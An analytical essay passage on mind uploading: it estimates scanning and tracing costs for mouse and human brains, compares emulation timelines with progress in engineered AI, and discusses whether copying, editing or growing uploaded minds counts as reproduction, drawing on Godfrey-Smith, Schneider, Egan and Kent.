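The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS consortium, which made it, first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, then sliced and imaged the tissue. Software traced the neurons through the images, and by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells.

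Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute simulated a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. When they showed it moving stripes, its neurons fired at realistic rates and responded most strongly to particular directions, as a mouse's neurons do. A later study found that the model's pattern of electric currents across the cortex was wrong, and improved it by adjusting the connections. The model includes too little of the brain to find food or remember a maze.

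In 2025, Wang and colleagues took another approach, training an artificial neural network without a wiring map. It learned from 900 minutes of brain recordings from mice watching films, and could then predict how individual neurons would respond to films it hadn't seen. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the network is a simulation rather than an emulation, however well it predicts those responses.

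A mouse's brain is also too deep for current methods to record in full. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying smaller animals to learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then applying what they learn to mice and people. A young zebrafish is a good candidate because it is transparent and has only about 100,000 neurons. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 of them in one fish for two hours, and are mapping the same fish's brain. If they can predict what its neurons do from their shapes and connections, the plan will look much more promising. It could still fail in a mouse, whose neurons are larger and more complicated.

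The largest map of human brain tissue also covers a cubic millimetre, which surgeons removed from a woman's temporal cortex while treating her epilepsy. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct the reconstruction of each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected neurons.

Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues' Digital Twin Brain has 86 billion, and runs 65 to 119 times slower than real time on 14,012 graphics processors. Its builders used ordinary brain scans to decide how densely to connect each region with the others, but the individual connections are statistical guesses. The simulation has 47.8 trillion connections, while a person's neocortex alone has about 164 trillion synapses. It can reproduce brain-scan signals from people doing a visual task, though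 its builders had tuned it to match such signals. It shows that computers can now run networks of this size, which is only one of the things an upload needs.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The chemistry that electron microscopes miss is still a problem. Two synapses that look alike may respond differently because they have different receptors, the proteins that detect a signal from the neighbouring neuron. Researchers may be able to recover some of this information from a synapse's shape. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same connections, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Newer staining methods can also identify about 20 proteins in one piece of tissue, but nobody knows how many a faithful emulation would need.

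Plasticity is a harder problem, because a scan shows only one moment. Besides the changes in synaptic strength that Miller described, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones over days and weeks. Researchers understand these slow changes least, and an upload would need to reproduce them to remember what happened a month ago.

One of the best-known rules modellers use for learning is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If neuron A fires a few hundredths of a second before neuron B, the connection from A to B gets stronger, and if B fires first, it gets weaker. This simple version can't explain what happens when neurons fire in rapid bursts, so modellers have added terms for groups of spikes or for the calcium that flows into the cell, which fit laboratory experiments better. No one knows whether the improved rules would keep a whole emulated brain stable through a year of ordinary life.

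It is hard to find out how a synapse changes, because a scan shows it at only one moment. A medium-sized synapse in a woman's hippocampus might have been growing all week or might have shrunk the night before, and the scan would look the same. A modeller needs to know what that synapse would have done next. To learn this, researchers would have to image a synapse, let the neurons fire in a known pattern, and image it again. But the imaging methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue the first time.

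Researchers have imperfect ways around this. They can measure living synapses repeatedly in a slice or a dish, although neurons may follow different rules there than in an awake animal. They can also grow many similar neurons, treat groups of them in different ways, and destroy each group at a different time. They can then learn how a typical synapse changes, but not how any single one did.

The rules may at least be much the same in everyone. If so, scientists need to discover them only once, mostly in animals, and can then apply them to each person's scan. But drugs, hormones and genetic differences affect learning, so some details would have to be worked out for each person.

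Destroying the brain also limits which mistakes a team can fix. If it kept the slices, it might be able to stain them later for a protein it had missed, but it could no longer record the brain's activity.

### How long would it take to scan a brain?

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Dividing it into cubes 10 nanometres wide, small enough to follow the finest fibres, gives 5 × 10^17 cubes. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for time lost between samples, image up to 200 million cubes a second:

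5 × 10^17 cubes ÷ (2 × 10^8 cubes per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years.

One microscope would therefore take 80 years, and twenty would take four. This is a projection, since nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain in this way. A human brain, at about 1,200 cubic centimetres, is 2,400 times larger:

80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years.

To finish in four years, a project would need about 48,000 microscopes. At $500,000 to $10 million each, they would cost $24 billion to $480 billion to buy, and about as much again to maintain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a higher estimate of 30,000 microscopes for ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years, compared with about 192,000 for the four-year project.

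The simplest way to save time is to use larger cubes. Specialists usually say they need cubes 10 to 20 nanometres wide to see synapses properly. Going from 10 to 20 nanometres cuts the number of cubes to an eighth and the total imaging time to about 24,000 microscope-years. But software might then more often lose track of the thinnest axons, which are only about 50 nanometres across.

Expansion microscopy could save more. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, spreading everything apart evenly so that an ordinary light microscope can show single synapses. It can also show proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used it to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take around 900,000 microscope-years,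 much longer than with electron microscopy.

But their microscope was a standard one, not designed for speed. Another instrument, ExA-SPIM, collects data about 56 times as fast, though its images are currently too coarse for tracing every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with the standard microscope's sharper images, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years.

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Has anyone shown that it works on a small sample? |
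|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 10-nanometre cubes | 190,000 | Yes |
| Electron microscopy, 20-nanometre cubes | 24,000 | Not at this speed with reliable tracing |
| Expansion microscopy, standard microscope | 900,000 | Yes |
| Expansion microscopy, much faster microscope | 16,000 | No |

An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000 to build, so 16,000 of them, which could scan a human brain in a year, would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. That estimate excludes staff, buildings and tissue preparation, and each extra round of staining and imaging would add to the time. Even so, the faster method would make the cost of scanning a person more like that of a very large scientific project than a large share of a national economy.

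People or software would then have to trace the neurons. If people spent three and a half hours correcting each one, as they did for the human sample, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, an AI system that Januszewski and colleagues described in 2025, makes correction about 84 times as fast on good images. Even at that speed, the work would occupy 1.8 million people for a year. Further progress in AI could remove most of this labour, and tracing is probably the part of the job that AI will speed up most.

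Storage looks manageable by comparison. The raw images of a human brain would require more than 2 zettabytes, perhaps an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. That would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could probably store.

### When might somebody emulate a human brain?

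Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, gives estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that depend on somebody first emulating a brain of fewer than a million neurons. A convincing mouse emulation might then cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and the first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s.

Schons calls these figures optimistic and gives them very wide error bars. The costs could easily be ten times higher. Emulating a mouse brain could take another ten years and a human brain another 20 to 50, which would put the first human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

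Nobody has yet met his starting condition. The fruit fly is small enough, but Eon's model can't learn and relies on a body that can already walk. His cost estimates also seem to depend on much better tools. Just correcting a mouse's wiring map could have cost $1 billion at 2023 prices, and tens of billions of dollars would barely buy the electron microscopes needed to scan a human brain, even the cheapest ones. Expansion microscopy or another equally fast method would have to work.

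Faster AI might bring the dates forward, but Schons doubts it would do so by as much as people familiar with AI may expect. Emulating a brain takes dozens of steps, many of which have to happen in order. If AI made tracing instantaneous, technicians would still have to wait for chemicals to soak into the tissue, and neurons in a dish would still take weeks to mature. More money would buy more microscopes and let teams try several methods at once, but it would do less to shorten experiments in which an animal has to learn something and remember it a month later.

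The first human emulation might also be a generic model that combined data from many people, or one that couldn't form new memories. The first upload could therefore come years after the event Schons is trying to date.

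## Has engineered AI already settled the order?

Engineered AI has almost settled the order. By December 2026, engineers had built AI that could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, while nobody had made an emulated worm that could learn. No engineered system has clearly reached AGI as defined here, so none has strictly refuted any reading of the necessity claim. But even if Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is right, uploads could come first only if AI stopped short of AGI for about twenty years.

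### How close is engineered AI?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

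The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length, ignoring failed attempts and the small number of people tested. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size equals about four months of growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has little more trouble with a 30-minute task than with a 2-minute one, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Models have made most of their progress since early 2025 on tasks longer than 30 minutes, so the recent growth doesn't come from easy gains.

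A more serious objection, from Ramez Naam, is that benchmarks are much tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

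Even an error this large would probably not change the order. Suppose the true horizon is only 40 minutes, about 1/41 of METR's figure, and doubles once a year. Models would still reach year-long tasks in about 2038, roughly ten years before Schons's earliest date for a human emulation. Doing year-long software tasks isn't the same as being an AGI, but engineers would have about a decade to make up the difference.

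The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During testing, the new model also designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

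Anthropic reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which meant writing it out in enough detail for a computer to check every step. This is weaker evidence of generality than the freelance projects, because the argument already existed and the computer could detect mistakes.

AI is weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is vague or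 slow to confirm, such as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

Anthropic reports a similar weakness in Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of a trial in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Of 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. But the model also showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

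### Which readings survive?

The answer depends on what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Other definitions require less or more.

| What a machine must do to count as an AGI | Has engineered AI done it? | What happens to the necessity claim |
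|---|---|---|
| Do many kinds of intellectual work better than most people | Yes | All three readings are refuted |
| Do most economically valuable work at least as well as people | Not yet | The timing and ability readings are badly strained |
| Do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people (the definition used here) | Not yet | The timing and ability readings are badly strained |
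| Do all that and also be conscious | Nobody knows | All three readings survive, but an upload might fail the test too |

The timing reading is the hardest to defend, because it predicts that AI will stall soon and stay stalled for decades. The ability reading doesn't depend on a date, but its defenders must say what engineers will never manage. In 2009 they could have pointed to common sense or a children's story. Now they have to argue that good judgement is beyond human engineers, even though those things turned out not to be. That may be true, but none of the weaknesses above looks like one that only a copied brain could overcome.

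The impossibility reading is harder to test. A system that falls even slightly short of AGI can't prove that AGI is possible without a brain. The results do undermine one reason for believing the impossibility reading, which is that only something organised like a brain could do original intellectual work.

It is easy to hold engineered AI to a higher standard than uploads. The Remote Labor Index compares a model with a different professional for each project. An uploaded contract lawyer would probably fail most projects outside her field and score well below 41%, yet she has a good claim to be an AGI. A fair reply is that she could learn a new trade, given a few years and working plasticity, and neither the index nor METR's time horizons test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job over months or years. But giving AI that ability is a much smaller task than the one Hanson had in mind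 in 1994, when engineers still had nearly all of a mind to design.

A stricter definition of AGI supports the timing reading only if uploads are held to a looser standard. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If only full automation counts as AGI, uploads could come first even if the first human emulation takes until the 2090s. But full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, and the first upload wouldn't automate all labour either. The median for full automation had also come forward by 48 years since the previous year's survey, and prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s for AGI.

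### Are language models partly copies of people?

The best remaining defence of the necessity claim is that engineers trained language models on an enormous record of human thought rather than really designing them. The models may therefore be partial copies of human minds, in which case copying came first.

There is something to this. In the first stage of training, a model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one word or piece of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Software then adjusts the model's connection strengths so that the word the writer actually used becomes more probable. For a text with words w₁ to wₙ, the aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

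−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁).

The model can reduce the sum a little by learning which words are common. To reduce the sum further, it has to learn more of what the writer knew. Suppose a passage works through an equation and ends "so x equals". A model that can solve the equation will predict the next word better than one that has only learned that small numbers are common. By training on trillions of words, a model learns much of what people know, along with their ways of explaining, arguing and solving problems. Engineers usually then train it on people's examples of good answers and their ratings of answers.

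The training leaves out much more, including how people's brains produced what they wrote and whatever they never put into words. A woman who writes 1,000 words a day for sixty years will leave about 130 megabytes of text. At a rough estimate of 100 bits for each of her 170 trillion synapses, describing her brain's connections would take about 2 petabytes, or 16 million times as much. Many of those bits may have little to do with how she thinks, but her writing doesn't determine the ones that do. A language model also blends the writing of millions of people, so it has no one person's memories or character.

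A language model isn't an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. An emulation has to follow the same internal rule as the brain, but a language model is trained only to produce words similar to those people write. Two people may arrive at the same sentence through different mental processes, and the model may use another process.

The defence also stretches the word "copy" too far. A medical student learns most of her anatomy from books, and her knowledge depends on the people who wrote them, but she isn't a partial upload of those people. If learning from people's writing made something a copy of them, every educated person would be a copy. The necessity claim would then mean only that an AGI must learn from human beings. That may well be true, since nobody has built a general AI without human records. But human beings and their books already exist, and learning from them doesn't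 require scanning a brain, so this dependence gives no reason to expect uploads first.

Some of what the models can do doesn't come from imitation. With reinforcement learning, a model can try many solutions to a programming problem and learn from the ones that pass the tests, including solutions that nobody has written down. Fable 5.2 also couldn't have copied its answers to the two problems about black holes, because those problems were still open.

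The defence is right that writing a mind by hand was very hard, as Hanson supposed. He contrasted designing a mind with copying a brain, and engineers found an easier option between the two. They drew on human minds through writing already on the internet, and used training to find the program. This supports his doubts about hand-written AI but not his expectation that uploads might overtake it.

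### How long after AGI would uploads come?

If AGI arrives before mind uploading, it could help make the first upload. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers tend to expect AGI first, though opinions differ. The LessWrong memo on emulation that predicts AGI within twenty years also estimates how long uploading would take to follow. It assumes that a superintelligent AI does all the design, software and tracing almost instantly, leaving only physical work, most of which has to happen in sequence.

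| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemicals need weeks to soak in, and the imaging needs a huge number of microscopes |

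These ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo estimates a total of about six months if nearly everything goes right, but says it could easily take more than a year. Its summary suggests several years.

The first step is the least certain. Each measurement uses up a lab-grown neuron and might cost $30 to $100, but nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody has tried to learn the full set of rules for even one type of neuron.

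Simulating a synapse molecule by molecule wouldn't destroy it, so researchers could watch the same one throughout. At present a simulated measurement costs at least 1,000 times as much as a real one. An AI could lower this cost by inventing better algorithms, but it can't do much to make neurons grow faster. The team would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulation, so even the shortest estimate for this step is three months.

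The mouse stage might take longer than the memo allows. To test whether an emulated mouse can remember a maze after six weeks, a team has to wait six weeks for the living mouse used as a comparison. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before destroying a human brain, and look for slow changes in mood or personality that a short test would miss.

Scanning a human brain would also take about 16,000 microscope-years, even with a fast form of expansion microscopy that nobody has yet made to work. Finishing the imaging in four months would require 48,000 microscopes, and finishing in two would require 96,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. They could start building the microscopes while other teams were still growing neurons, but they would have to expand production more than a hundredfold within months, so six months looks unlikely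 even with a superintelligence running the project.

The delay would be longer if the first AGI were only about as capable as a good human researcher. The delay would also depend on whether anyone would pay for an upload. Hanson expected employers to pay, but they would already have AGI. Running one early emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, according to the memo, whereas Fable 5.2 can write a 2,000-word report for about 12 cents at Anthropic's current price of $40 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Scientists, governments and people who hoped to escape death might still pay for uploading, but the commercial race Hanson described would probably not happen.

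### Could uploads still come first?

Far more money would help, if it came early enough. Emulation research probably receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. A grant of $1 billion would equal decades of current spending. But a field with fewer than 500 people can't use that much quickly, because building laboratories and training staff takes years. According to the memo, the money would probably have almost no useful effect if AGI arrives within five years. Money spent early could also be wasted, since a team might map a whole mouse brain and then discover that it had failed to record a molecule that matters.

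Some researchers have considered a crash programme anyway. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion whose participants include Anders Sandberg, covers one such plan and whether barcoding could delay it. In barcoding, a virus gives each neuron its own genetic label, so researchers can map connections with DNA sequencing machines instead of microscopes. For an upload, the virus would have to reach all 86 billion neurons while the person was still alive. Nobody has yet mapped every synapse in a whole brain this way, and the labels don't record a neuron's shape or chemistry.

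A halt to AI development would give uploaders more time, but it would have to start before AGI and last for decades. If a halt has a chance h of collapsing in any given year, its chance of lasting T years is

(1 − h)^T.

If h is 5%, a halt that began now would have about a 32% chance of lasting until 2048, around Schons's optimistic date. If h is 10%, the chance falls to about 10%. If the first human emulation took until 2097, even a halt with an h of 5% would have less than a 3% chance of lasting long enough. The most helpful kind of halt would stop companies from training more capable models but let neuroscientists keep using existing ones to trace neurons and design experiments.

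The memo considers a later halt, starting once people have built AGI and become frightened of what might follow. It puts the chance that international politics would allow this at only 10%, even if uploads would be useful for safety. Such a halt might let uploads arrive before superintelligence, but they would still come after AGI.

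## Is making new minds from uploads a kind of reproduction?

The owners of the first upload will be able to copy it. They may also learn to edit it or combine it with other uploads, and some people think of the resulting minds as children. Most of these methods fit the definition of reproduction that philosophers of biology use. Running an exact copy may not count, because the copy may only be the same person running in a second place. Growing a mind in software from something like an embryo would be most like having a child, but it wouldn't require an upload.

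### Moravec's robot children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the idea well known in *Mind Children* (1988), but his children were mainly robots that engineers would build. *After Life* (1989), an article drawn from the book, forecasts cheap general-purpose robots by about 2000. They would learn to repeat actions that had succeeded and avoid those that had caused trouble. By about 2020 they would be able to imagine the results of actions before taking them, and by about 2030 their makers could add excellent reasoning software bought from the AI industry. Moravec expects these "artificial progeny" to design even more intelligent successors. Leithauser's New Yorker review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), quotes its prediction that "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

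Moravec turns to uploading because he doesn't want people to spend a very long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. In his version of gradual replacement, a robot surgeon works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. The patient presses a button to switch between each layer and the program that would replace it, and the surgeon removes the tissue only if the patient notices no difference. The surgeon already thoroughly understands the brain's structure, so in Moravec's account advanced robots come before uploads and make them possible.

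Laura Spinney returned to the idea in a Guardian article of 31 May 2026, *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* It opens with a guest's memory of a Silicon Valley dinner party, where the host told a table of AI workers that they belonged to the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, because people could upload their consciousness instead.

Uploading yourself isn't a substitute for having children, because at best it prolongs your own life. Hanson's comparison of copying an upload to having a child is better, since a copy at least adds to the number of minds.

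### What biologists mean by reproduction

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith starts with a simple definition. According to Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, reproduction has three parts:

- A new individual comes into existence.
- One or more particular individuals are mainly responsible for producing it.
- The parents and the new individual are of the same kind, broadly understood.

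Reproduction differs from growth, from things appearing without parents, and from making tools or waste. An engineer who builds a robot has made a tool, unless people and robots count as the same kind of thing. A robot that builds another robot is more plausibly a parent.

All three parts have hard cases. Thousands of aspen trees may grow from one root system, for example, and botanists disagree about whether a new trunk is a new individual or more of the old one. Some biologists count only genetically distinct plants as individuals. Godfrey-Smith rejects this as a general rule because bacteria divide into near-identical copies yet clearly evolve. He thinks two separate, countable things can be parent and offspring even if they are exact duplicates.

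The philosopher James Griesemer defines reproduction more strictly, requiring offspring to contain material from their parents and to develop before they can reproduce. An upload running on a second computer contains no part of the first computer, and it starts out as an adult, so Griesemer would probably call it a copy and not an offspring. Godfrey-Smith offers retroviruses such as HIV as a counterexample. A retrovirus gets its genetic sequence into a cell's DNA, and the cell later builds new viruses out of its own materials. The new viruses usually contain nothing from the old one and hardly develop, yet they inherit its peculiarities and evolve. Uploads, like viruses, would depend on outside machinery to copy them.

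A line of descendants can evolve by natural selection if its members vary, if the variation affects how many offspring they have, and if offspring tend to inherit it. Biologists measure the last of these as heritability, which is roughly how much of a difference between parents shows up as a difference between their offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives an example. A parent of size 0.75 has three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and a parent of size 1 has four with an average size of 0.90. Heritability is then

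h² = (0.90 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

Most of the difference between the parents has disappeared. But the larger parent had more offspring, so the population's average size still rises slightly, from 0.875 to about 0.879. Natural selection therefore doesn't need exact copying.

### Copying and editing

People could make new minds in at least five ways. The table assumes that each method works and that an accurate upload counts as an AGI, whether or not it is conscious.

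| New mind | What it inherits | What is new | Upload, AGI or both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy running in parallel | Everything | A second running program | Both |
| Copy that has its own experiences | Everything up to the moment of copying | Later memories, skills and habits | Both |
| Edited copy | Whatever the editor leaves alone | The edits and their side effects | Both, until the edits remove too much of the person |
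| Mind combined from two uploads | Some memories, skills or traits from each | The combination | An AGI, but not an upload of either parent |
| Mind grown in software | A plan for building a brain | Nearly everything it knows | An AGI only |

Once somebody has made an upload, copying it should be easy. If an upload takes up 10,000 terabytes, as Sandberg and Bostrom estimate, a connection of 100 gigabits a second could transmit it in about nine days. Scanning another person's brain would take thousands of microscope-years.

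Exact copying gives a heritability of 1, but it creates no variety. Suppose a firm has two uploaded accountants, one who checks 8 tax returns an hour and one who checks 10. The firm makes one copy of the slower accountant and three of the faster. The average across all six rises from 9 returns an hour to 9.3, but none can check more than 10.

Copies of an upload start out identical, but experience makes them different. If two copies of an uploaded contract lawyer receive different work, one may become an expert on patents and the other on divorce. Any later copy of the patent lawyer will already know patent law, whereas a human patent lawyer's child would have to learn it.

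Copying uploads would differ greatly from biological reproduction. Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term "replicator" for anything that gets copied, denied that organisms are replicators, partly because they can't pass on changes to their own structure. Biologists have since found some exceptions. An upload could pass on every such change, so it would be a replicator, unlike the person it came from.

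Editing could produce larger changes. Moravec expects that an upload running a thousand times faster than a person would become bored easily, so it would alter its program to delay boredom and then enlarge its memory to keep up with its longer trains of thought. An upload that makes these changes to itself and keeps no earlier version hasn't reproduced. If it instead changes a copy and goes on running unchanged, there are two individuals, and the new one can pass its edits on.

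An edited copy stops being an upload when it no longer has the original person's memories and character. If a woman's copy is edited to have a longer attention span, it is presumably still an upload of her. A copy given somebody else's childhood memories probably isn't, though it could still be an AGI.

### Could two uploads have a child?

Moravec also expects uploads to merge their memories. Two copies of one person could combine their memories from after they separated, labelling each with the body that had the experience. Later, different people could exchange skills and attitudes, until most of what anyone remembered had happened to somebody else. He compares this to sex, which combines genes into a temporary bundle and reshuffles them in the next generation.

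The comparison with sexual reproduction makes merging uploads sound too easy. Before sex cells form, matching chromosomes line up and swap equivalent stretches of DNA, so each cell still gets a complete set of genes. Individual neurons in Jane's brain have no such counterparts in Ahmed's. Even worms, whose neurons do match, are wired differently from one another. A program that took half its connections from Jane and half from Ahmed would most likely not work at all.

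Merging two copies of Jane should be easier if they separated only last week, since nearly all their neurons would still correspond. But to give Jane's copy Ahmed's knowledge of Arabic, engineers would have to find out how his brain stores the language and rewrite it in a form hers could use. That would require the kind of understanding of the brain that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

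### Growing a mind

Programmers could start with a child's mind instead of copying an adult's. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain, like a new notebook, had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the program fairly easy to write. He guessed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

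Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. A series of such machines could therefore be a line of descent with inherited variation, though more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Like his child machine, language models get nearly all their knowledge from training.

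The novelist Greg Egan imagines something closer to birth in *Diaspora* (1997). In the year 2975, a community of software people called Konishi polis uses a program, the conceptory, to create its children. A child may have one parent, two or twenty, and its traits depend partly on theirs, partly on their wishes and partly on chance. Each child grows from a "mind seed", a string of instructions that works like a genome. Very occasionally the conceptory makes an orphan, a child with no parents. Making an orphan isn't reproduction by Godfrey-Smith's definition, even though the orphan grows in the same way as the other children.

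In the story, the first mind seeds were translated from human DNA. According to a passage from the novel quoted on BookWyrm, a website for readers, the translation was imperfect. It replaced the biochemistry with instructions that had broadly the same effects, and lost some human diversity.

Egan's shortcut would save a lot of computing. A simulation that grew a brain from real DNA would have to model genes switching on and off, which by Sandberg and Bostrom's figures takes 10,000 times as much computing as an upload at the level of electrophysiology. But to use the shortcut, scientists would have to know what each relevant gene contributes to a mind, and they are a long way from that.

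A mind grown this way would be an AGI if it reached ordinary adult abilities, but it would not be an upload, because it wasn't modeled on anyone's brain. Its parents wouldn't have to be uploads either, since two living people could supply the DNA. An uploaded couple could do so only if someone had kept samples of theirs, because a scan of neurons and synapses doesn't include a readable genome. This method, the one most like reproduction, is therefore also the least dependent on uploading. If it worked before anyone had made an upload, it would refute the claim that uploading must come first.

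### Is a copy someone new?

A mind that has been grown is clearly a new person, if it is a person at all, but a copy of an adult is harder to judge. In an extract from her book *Artificial You* (2019), published in Nautilus, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the copy is someone new. Her example is Jake Sullivan, a character in Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android, expecting to wake up healthy. After the scan, he is still lying in the machine with his tumour, while the android remembers Jake's life and is equally sure of being Jake.

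Schneider says only the man in the scanner can be Jake, because he has followed a continuous path through space and time, and that the android is no more Jake than an identical twin would be. If she is right, every upload is a new person, and a procedure that destroys the brain kills the patient, as Gubrud also argued.

On the rival branching view, both are Jake. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends this view against the common assumption that the original person's stream of consciousness continues only in the original body. One argument for it starts from the fact that people have survived losing either half of the brain. Suppose surgeons could separate the halves of Jake's brain and keep both working. He would have survived with only the left half or only the right, so it would be strange if he ceased to exist because both halves lived. On the branching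 view he continues as both, and the two become different people as their experiences diverge.

Schneider's test works better for a man and an android than for two programs. Companies often move software by copying it to a new server and deleting the old version. By her test, an upload would die every time this happened, even if it started a sentence on the old server and finished it on the new one. That seems implausible for routine maintenance. But an upload's own impression wouldn't show that it had survived. In *Diaspora*, a copy of the character Yatima wakes in a robot body and notices nothing unusual, but a new person with Yatima's memories would notice nothing either.

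Whether exact copying meets the first part of Godfrey-Smith's definition when the individuals are persons depends on the answer. If Schneider is right, it does, and an upload who makes a copy has become a parent. If the branching view is right, copying at first resembles an aspen growing another trunk, and a second person appears only as the two lives diverge. Goldwater reaches a similar conclusion in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*. He argues that a mind could survive uploading only if it were something abstract, which could have many instances, as a novel has many copies. On this account, an exact copy would be another instance of the same mind.

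A biologist could study a population of copied uploads without settling any of this. Biologists call it reproduction when a bacterium splits in two, even though nobody can say which half is the parent. They only need to know how many individuals there are and which came from which, and running programs are easy to count. But someone who makes a copy because she wants a child needs to know whether there will be anyone new to look after.

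### Is it right to make them?

The identity question also affects consent. On the branching view, Jane can consent to copying for both people who will wake up, because both will be her. On Schneider's view, she is deciding for someone else, as every parent does, but this new person will begin life as an adult who remembers marrying Jane's husband and isn't married to him.

Experiments in editing and growing minds can fail. The conceptory in Egan's novel has to try new variations in its seeds because a community that refused all change might stagnate, but reckless change could drive its children mad. Testing whether a new seed is safe requires growing a child from it, which puts that child at risk.

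In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) asks whether it is worth making many copies of one person. He assumes that uploads are conscious and remain the people they came from. In his thought experiment, Alice, Bob and several others are 21 and terminally ill, and there is just time to scan them. We can then either run Alice's life N times or run the lives of N different people once each. Every life would be equally good. Each would take place in its own simulated world, cut off from ours, so Alice's copies would live identical lives and never learn about one another.

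If the value of a life is V and values simply add up, both choices are worth N × V. Copying Alice would then be the better choice, because it needs only one scan. Kent describes two intuitions against this. According to what he calls replication futility, a thousand identical lives are worth no more than one:

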